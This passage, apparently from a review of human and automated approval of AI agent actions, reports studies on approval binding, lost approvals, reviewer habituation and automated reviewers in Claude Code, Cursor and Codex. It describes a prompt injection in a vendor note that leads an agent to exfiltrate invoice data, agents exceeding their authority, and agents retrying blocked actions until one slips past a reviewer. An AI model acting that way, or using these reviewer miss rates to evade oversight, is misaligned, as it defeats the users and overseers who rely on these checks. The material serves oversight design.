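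Kodathala and colleagues set out a fuller version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Trusted software outside the agent turns the pending call into a standard description of its effect. This includes the tool, the arguments, the session and the person for whom the agent is acting, but not the agent's own explanation.
2. It computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the description changes.
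3. It builds the approval message from the same description, so that the person sees what the digest covers.
4. The person's approval carries the digest, a number for one-time use and an expiry time.
5. The trusted software runs only the stored call, and marks the approval as used.

The call may run only if the digest of the effect about to happen matches the digest of the effect Ana approved. Otherwise the approval lapses and the harness has to ask again.

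The same arguments can have a different effect later, so matching them is not always enough. A call to send "report.csv" looks identical after someone replaces the file's contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore bind the approval to a fingerprint of the file or other item, and any later change invalidates the approval. If the reviewer edits the item, the record holds fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go out. They also keep the policy version and the evidence the reviewer saw fixed. For Ana, the description should include the refund. If she agreed to cancel a seat for a £90 refund and the airline now offers nothing, her approval should lapse even though the call is the same.

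Frameworks can depart in small ways from the call the reviewer approved. Pydantic's framework, for example, checks the arguments again when the run resumes. If that check depends on the time or an account balance, the tool can receive different values from the ones the reviewer saw. A strict harness would detect the difference and request approval again.

An approval that lapses after every trivial change leads to more requests. Kodathala and colleagues allow a person to approve a range for a named field, with every other argument fixed, a limit on the number of uses and an expiry date. For example, Ana could agree to any refund of at least £85. This seems better than letting the harness determine which changes are too small to matter, because Ana can see the range when she agrees to it.

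Bindschaedler and colleagues also allow an earlier human decision to be reused, but only if the policy is the same, the relevant context matches exactly after the software has put it in a standard form, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. The harness then writes a new record for the new action. If the contexts don't match, a person must decide again.

The evidence for this design is still limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on artificial workflow plans, where it rejected those with a missing or misplaced approval, and on 271,035 past records from code review, translation and writing assistance. The design is feasible, but its practical benefit is unknown because they did not compare it with an approval system in real use. It works only if the component that checks the approval is the only one that holds the credential for the action. If the agent also has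 the airline password, for example, the harness cannot enforce the check.

### Whether the answer controls what happens

People tend to assume that an approved action will happen and a rejected one will not. Deng and colleagues tested both assumptions by looking at the resulting changes in orders, accounts and messages, rather than at what the agent reported:

| Part of the system | Test | Approved actions | Rejected actions |
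|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retail tasks with three models, 300 approvals and 300 rejections | 293 completed | None happened |
| CrewAI, a framework for agents | Resuming after a pause, 672 approvals and 672 rejections | 336 never ran | None happened |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | Two approvals sent together, nine runs | One of the two lost every time | Not the point of the test |
| Public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool | 59 workflows | All ran | 4 ran anyway |

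The models never carried out a rejected action, and most failures came from the software around them. CrewAI kept the approval but lost track of the work waiting for it. After the scheduling was fixed, all 672 approved actions ran. In Google's kit, both actions ran when their two approvals arrived separately, but one action disappeared when the approvals arrived in the same response.

The n8n failures are more alarming. Three of the four workflows contained an approval step but never checked the reviewer's answer, so they sent a customer message, queued a video or published a post whatever the reviewer decided. The fourth followed its rejection path but then wrote "Approved" in the record. An inspection that only looked for an approval step would have passed all four.

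These figures are not rates for agents in general, because Deng and colleagues chose tasks that were likely to expose problems, repeated many of them and picked workflows whose approval paths were easy to interpret. But the failures were reproducible, and developers could find similar ones by testing each approval step with both "yes" and "no".

Whether it is safe to lose an approval depends on the action. If the agent asks whether to cancel a duplicate payment and the framework loses the "yes", the payment goes through. Some of the seven approvals that the models left unfinished are easier to defend than others. In one case, the model asked again about a cancellation the customer had already approved. In another, it had found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm the exchange, as a good agent should.

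### A permitted file with forbidden contents

The reviewer needs to see the exact call, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which that is not enough. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

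The file contains the data the user said must not leave, but the request looks fine because the user has allowed the email tool and the auditor is an approved recipient. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, since recognising it requires connecting the pending action to earlier steps. A payment to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, which is visible in the call itself.

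The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined consequence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the pending call would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

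The statement comes from a monitor that records what the agent's tools did, not from the agent's own account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor labels the file with the sources of everything that went into it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind item *z*, and the agent builds a new item *z*′ from *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then *L*(*z*′) includes *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ). This rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps a sensitive source in the set even if none of its contents ended up in the new file.

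In the invoice case, the monitor has to check how the agent derived the file as well as its ancestry, because a proper file of totals would also come from the raw rows. A reviewer has the same problem, since "built from raw invoice rows" could describe either file. This is a good reason to let people open the underlying event, which records that the agent selected the raw rows.

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960. The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's restriction and a log of all events in time order. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

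| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may also have helped, but this is uncertain. After adjustment for the type of task and other differences, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger probably saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log. It gave no advantage for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests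 with each interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The first two interfaces did not show people the user's restriction, which they needed to know, so the 55.0% is not evidence of carelessness. A real user who had typed "summary totals only" a few minutes earlier might remember it, in which case displaying it would help less than it did here. It could easily help as much after a long run, or for a reviewer who never saw the original request.

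Unsafe requests were also far more common in the study than they should be in ordinary use. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved the same proportions of safe and unsafe requests as in the study. Replacing the short description with the ledger would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals, but people would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and take twice as long over each decision. That could be worthwhile for sending company records outside but not for moving files between folders. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, so the proportions would probably change too.

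The monitor can also block actions without showing anything to a person. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models. In runs that contained malicious material, blocking reduced unsafe actions from 52 to 6 of 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The effect was larger than that of any of the screens, but it depends on a complete record of events. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught 63.8% of cumulative violations instead of 86.2%, and blocking every uncertain case stopped many legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, which seems a better use of a reviewer's time than asking about everything.

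### Faster review and false confidence

A display can make review easier without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, participants ran tasks themselves with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it tiring and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. A trace that repeats the agent's account can also mislead someone who reads it. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping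 cart when the cart held only two.

The second study tested three ways of summarising an agent's trace. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. They identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' explanations for their mistakes are more informative, because they show that people often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

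Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into the full trace, linking each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. In the third study, which also used finished tasks, people who correctly caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The study had only twelve participants, so all of these differences are imprecise, and the difference in confidence is only just distinguishable from zero.

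The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. Someone scanning the list would then see a sign of success where the agent had made a mistake.

Hossain and colleagues did not find the same problem. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But every consequence statement in that study was correct, so it did not test what happens when the monitor makes a mistake. They propose testing this next by giving reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

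## How carefully people review approval requests

Ana can tap "Allow" without reading anything on the approval screen, even if it shows the exact call, the refund and Ben's name. The largest set of data on this comes from Claude Code, where a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

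Many users turn off some or all approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode with requests switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request. These rules often allow more than they appear to. For example, a rule that allows every Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

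So the 97% covers only the requests that people still saw, and it leaves out the users who had the least patience for them. It also describes a practice that is no longer standard. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in recent versions, terminal sessions start with an automated reviewer checking actions in the user's place.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it because careful and careless users can have the same one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a careful person would refuse 30 of them. A user who judges every request correctly approves 97%, and so does a user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random, though the second user stops only about one of those 30.

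The approval rate depends on the share of requests that deserve refusal (*p*), the probability that the person refuses one of those (*d*), and the probability that the person refuses one of the others (*f*):

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Only *d* and *f* describe how well someone reviews, and the approval rate doesn't determine either. If just one request in 1,000 deserved refusal, perfect review would produce a rate of 99.9%, and a user who approved 97% would be refusing too often. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands. The rise from the 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less attentive, but better agents would also raise the rate.

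The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people don't say yes to everything. But users have more reasons to reject a plan than a single action, so the higher rate doesn't show that they read plans and ignore single actions. A plan arrives before the work starts and contains many choices a user might want to change, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a better one. A request to run a test suite contains much less to disagree with. Some of the gap between 3% and 39% would remain even if people read both kinds of request with equal care.

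People can also engage closely with an agent's proposals without judging them independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts used a coding agent to study data and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know it had an assigned preference. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

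The result is a reason for caution about the 39% figure, because users may reject a plan over details and still accept the agent's view of what the task requires. However, choosing a statistical method differs from approving a plan, and the analysts did nothing wrong by following the agent, since both options were defensible.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring how well people review approval requests requires showing them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

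Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. With a sample this large, chance alone could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way, but it is harder to tell what the figure measures.

Anthropic does not report how often the same testers refused harmless requests, which is the most important missing number. The 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands shows that testers could recognize some of them only if they refused harmless requests less often. The 3% refusal rate in ordinary use is a rough substitute, although it comes from other people doing other work. If that rate is used for comparison, testers early in a session could tell dangerous commands from routine ones at least some of the time, while those who had seen 50 requests hardly could.

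The testers also had little to lose. A command that would wipe a disk is much less frightening in somebody else's practice environment than on a computer that holds years of your work. A person paid to complete a session may also reasonably assume that clicking "yes" is part of the job. These conditions probably lowered the refusal rate, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised it. The rate among developers working on their own projects could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

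Because each tester saw only one dangerous request, the trial does not show whether about one person in seven reviews carefully and catches nearly everything, or whether everyone catches about one dangerous request in seven. In the first case, an organisation could give the job to the careful reviewers, but in the second, no choice of reviewer would help much.

The same limitation affects the fall from 17% to 5%, which compares different people rather than following each tester over time. The comparison is mostly fair if the experimenters chose the moment of the swap at random, but Anthropic does not say how they chose it. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so the group that had seen 50 may have included more careless people from the start.

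Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the trial in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default, and that reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a good reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss the finding. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that constant requests do not lead to safe behaviour. He had doubts instead about Anthropic's separate claims on resisting attacks, and wanted more independent confirmation of them.

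People did much better in the experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, where bad requests were common, than in Anthropic's trial, where testers met one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. That rarity is a plausible cause of the gap, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Real use looks more like Anthropic's trial, so experiments with many bad requests probably make approval look safer than it is.

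Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that people will usually approve a rare dangerous request in a long, routine session, but poor evidence for any particular percentage. Ana would see only a few requests per trip, so a decline in care that starts after dozens of requests may never affect her. But even testers who were early in their sessions approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

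### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer about how they handle them:

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
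| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| They look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and even that figure may be too high because people have reason to overstate how careful they are. It is also hard to reconcile with the 70.1% who said they pay close attention to permissions. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become less careful than reported it.

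The interviews suggest why some developers stop reviewing requests carefully. One worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, let the agent generate the code and tested it afterwards.

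Most respondents (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but a person has to look at a request to notice that it is a deletion. Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command in 86% of cases, so either many of them didn't look at the command or they saw it and weren't concerned by it.

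Developers also supervise agents in ways other than approving requests. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% check the result at the end. Someone who ignores requests may still be watching the agent. That may be enough for code they can restore, but it would not be enough for a payment or an email, which can no longer be taken back by the time anyone objects.

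In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers who are careful with an agent's code are also careful about its actions. Their survey asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or connected tools, and 64% often approved at least one type this way.

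The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is a problem because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the code, so a developer who reads every line may still miss it. The habit of inspecting diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, did seem to carry over to approval requests. Developers who inspected them were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without careful review.

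Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, because heavy users may both hear about more problems and answer more requests in ways that the adjustment missed. But the result suggests that warnings alone will not make people review requests more closely.

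Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. They did not compensate with other safeguards, so the most autonomous agents' requests may get the least scrutiny. Both surveys rely on volunteers' reports about themselves, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of their submissions as hurried, duplicated or otherwise suspect. The surveys are better evidence of which habits go together than of how common each habit is.

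### Why attention fades

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps happening without consequence. After enough harmless requests, a person recognises the approval box and knows where the button is, but no longer takes in the text.

Security researchers studied how carefully people review permission requests and warnings long before AI agents. In a review of this work, Salerno and colleagues cite studies that found Android users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and had a limited understanding of them. Research on browser warnings, including a large field study by Akhawe and Felt in 2013, found that the way a warning was presented affected how people responded. Other work found that people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

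An agent's requests are harder to judge than older permission requests, such as a phone app asking for access to a fixed resource. A coding agent may propose a command the user has never seen, and the user has to work out what it would do and whether it belongs to the task. This makes habituation more dangerous, because two requests can look alike but differ in the one detail that matters.

The decline in Anthropic's trial may have causes other than habituation. The testers may have been tired, in which case a break would help. They may also have learned, correctly, that nearly every request was harmless and decided that reading was not worth the time. At the median speed of participants in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw the exact arguments, reviewing 100 requests a day would take 39 minutes. Requests are also only part of what there is to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026)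 found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

If people are making that calculation, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to work, but sending them fewer requests, each more likely to matter, might help. A new layout could restore attention that has faded through habit, but probably only until people get used to the layout.

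If someone has clicked "Allow" forty times, a harness that learns from past approvals could infer that the person wants such actions to run automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, since repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. If the person was approving out of habit, the harness would stop asking just when they had stopped thinking about the requests.

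### When careful reading would not have helped

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness. They traced each report to causes in the model, the harness or the user's review. Many reports had more than one cause, and user review contributed to 105.

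It would be easy to read this as 105 people who failed to pay attention, but it means something else. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, so there was no request to read. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. (A few reports belong to both groups.)

In one example of an unclear approval request, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval request shows a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches the file for both words. A programmer can work out what the script does, but that takes much longer than reading "change this word in this file". The request also includes an option to stop asking about the editing command altogether, which is a far bigger decision than whether to allow this one edit.

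Short requests can be just as opaque. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the request does not show. Even a very careful reader could approve it and lose all their files.

Zhong and colleagues argue that users who switch off approval requests accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In one report, a Cursor user had a sensible reason to disable deletion protection, which was to let the agent remove some duplicate files. But the protection stayed off afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

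These reports cannot show how often approval fails, because people write about disasters and rarely about a request they read and refused without losing anything. The reports also don't prove that too many requests lead people to turn off approval requests, though this fits the interviews and Anthropic's usage data. They do show that more careful reading would not have prevented every failure, because some requests never appeared and others hid what the command would do.

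### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill it needs

So far the concern has been that people stop paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim, that supervising agents gradually makes people less able to supervise them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents make mistakes that testing before release and review of the finished output do not reliably catch, so someone has to supervise them as they work.
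2. This takes sustained attention, critical judgment, knowledge of the task and a grasp of what the agent is doing.
3. Extended use of automation weakens these abilities, partly because people get less practice.
4. Supervision therefore becomes less reliable the longer people rely on agents, and the rare emergencies that need skill most find them least prepared.

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the human operator with the hardest part and too little practice to do it well.

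The evidence is strongest for the loss of attention. Anthropic's trial and the surveys address it directly, but only for coding agents. Inattention is different from lost skill, since a developer who approves everything at five in the afternoon may still be able to review requests carefully the next morning.

There is also some direct evidence that people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits are reasonable most of the time. Because they reflect how developers choose to check, they don't show what developers could still do if they checked properly.

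The evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older kinds of automation and into AI assistants that do not act by themselves. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from approving a database command. Salerno and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which students using coding agents did better on the task at first but understood the code less well. But failing to learn something is different from losing an ability one already had. None of this evidence directly tests for that loss by measuring how well the same people catch agents' errors before and after months of supervising them.

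Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less critical. Evidence that people prefer models that agree with them does not show that approval clicks have already trained agents to get past their reviewers.

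The most natural objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to keep up. Neither reply rules out adaptation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted their attention to where it is more useful. But the interruptions don't show how many errors they missed, so we can't tell whether they became better at catching them.

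Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make sense even if the loss of skill turns out to be small. People could regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks, or write down their own view before seeing the agent's output. Organisations could also plant known errors in that output and record whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer misses several in a row, the organisation could give them a break, different duties or retraining.

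Anthropic's trial in effect gave each person one such test. An employer that repeated it on real projects, with harmless text in place of a real command, could learn things the trial left out, such as how often reviewers refuse good requests and how much they differ from one another. The employer would need to test each person several times, because someone who catches 80% of errors will miss a single planted error 20% of the time, but will miss two in a row only 4% of the time if the misses are independent.

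Testing reviewers with planted errors has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge performance, and that any measure tends to become less useful once people work towards it. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors and miss the real ones. But knowing that a bad request could appear at any time might make them read more carefully, whether or not the score measures their care accurately.

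## Automated reviewers that decide when to call a person

An automated reviewer, which checks tool calls in the user's place, isn't affected by boredom, so it could help catch dangerous commands that people approve in long, routine sessions. But when it wrongly allows an action, the action runs without anyone being asked.

### What the reviewer in Claude Code sees

Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Only some actions reach the reviewer, because Claude Code first tries to settle each one in a simpler way. According to Anthropic, the order is roughly:

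1. The user's standing rules come first. A "never" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are broad enough to run any code, such as one for every Python command.
2. The agent can read files and edit the project folder without review, apart from a list of protected files that includes its own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests.

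The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for lookups that change nothing. By default, it doesn't read the agent's comments or the results that tools return. Anthropic excluded the comments so that the agent couldn't argue for its actions, and excluded the results because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent. In Anthropic's tests, including both the comments and the results also made the reviewer worse at catching agents that exceeded their authority.

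Removing the results can hide a mistake from the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer like this one checked Ana's booking agent. It would see her request to move the trip and the call that cancels a seat, but not the lookup showing that the seat was Ben's. Claude Code makes an exception for one similar problem. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, it checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the reviewer.

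The reviewer decides in up to two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt, clears most actions. If the check flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%.

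In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

### How a block brings the person back

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of a rule such as "Data Exfiltration". It is also told to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The user sees a notification and can open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

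A user can also clear most blocks by typing a message that specifically names the action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites history on a shared repository, but "force-push this branch" does. The permission normally covers one action. Users can also forbid actions this way, for instance by writing "don't push". But Claude Code shortens the conversation in long sessions and may drop that message, so a "never" rule is safer.

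The reviewer should never approve some actions, whatever the user says. The built-in example is sending sensitive data to an outside destination, and organisations can add others. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Requests to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, normally go to the user instead of the reviewer. In a terminal, Claude Code refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

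If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying may find a version the reviewer allows. If the reviewer missed 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Variations on one action are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

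An unattended run may have nobody to ask. At launch, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit on blocked attempts. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A few mistaken blocks therefore no longer end a long job, but the agent can also keep trying without limit while nobody is watching.

### Auto-review in Cursor and Codex

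The code editor Cursor and OpenAI's Codex both have a feature called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes Cursor's reviewer as a small model that can open files before it decides, so it can check what a command such as "python script.py" would run. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, but the agent can often find another way, so only about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses.

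Codex sends an action to its reviewer only when the agent asks to go beyond its existing permissions, usually the limits of its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to approve or deny all 720.

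| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Actions that the sandbox and the list of allowed commands don't cover | Requests to go beyond existing permissions |
| Can it use file contents or tool results? | Mostly not | Yes, it can inspect files | Yes, it reads tool results and can run read-only checks |
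| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Not published | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| Default | On for interactive sessions | On for new users | Off |

OpenAI's guide *Auto-review* explains that a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it. Approval requests go to the user by default, and in the ChatGPT desktop app, people have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

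Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans in August 2026, and recent versions extend this to every plan. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published performance data cover only Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of how well the reviewer handles emails or bookings.

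### How many dangerous actions it catches

In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 paid testers, the reviewer judged the same dangerous commands as the people did. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
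| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The reviewer was clearly better than the testers at catching these commands. The table also suggests that having the same testers check the commands the reviewer let through would have added almost nothing. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, compared with about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's. So the commands that got past the reviewer were probably harder for people to spot too.

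The 89% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, where a dangerous action may be much less obvious. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the testers' sessions.

Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

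These users chose their own mode, so the difference may come from who chose each mode and for what work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more chances to do serious damage, even if people review well. People may also leave auto mode running for longer, which would bias the comparison in the other direction by giving the agent more time to do harm.

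The percentages also depend on which sessions Anthropic's system flagged. For example, ten harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 159 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 417. So if the system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because they contained attempts that the reviewer had blocked, the percentage would be lower even if harm hadn't decreased. Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total in each mode. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it's much weaker evidence than the trial.

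In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also commissioned a separate test from Trajectory Labs. In that test, attacks on Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time without a reviewer and 0% in auto mode. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review. Claude therefore resisted almost all the attacks without a reviewer, whereas Codex's reviewer made a large difference. In OpenAI's own tests, Codex's reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks of this kind and 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far without being attacked.

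### Requests that leave the limits unstated

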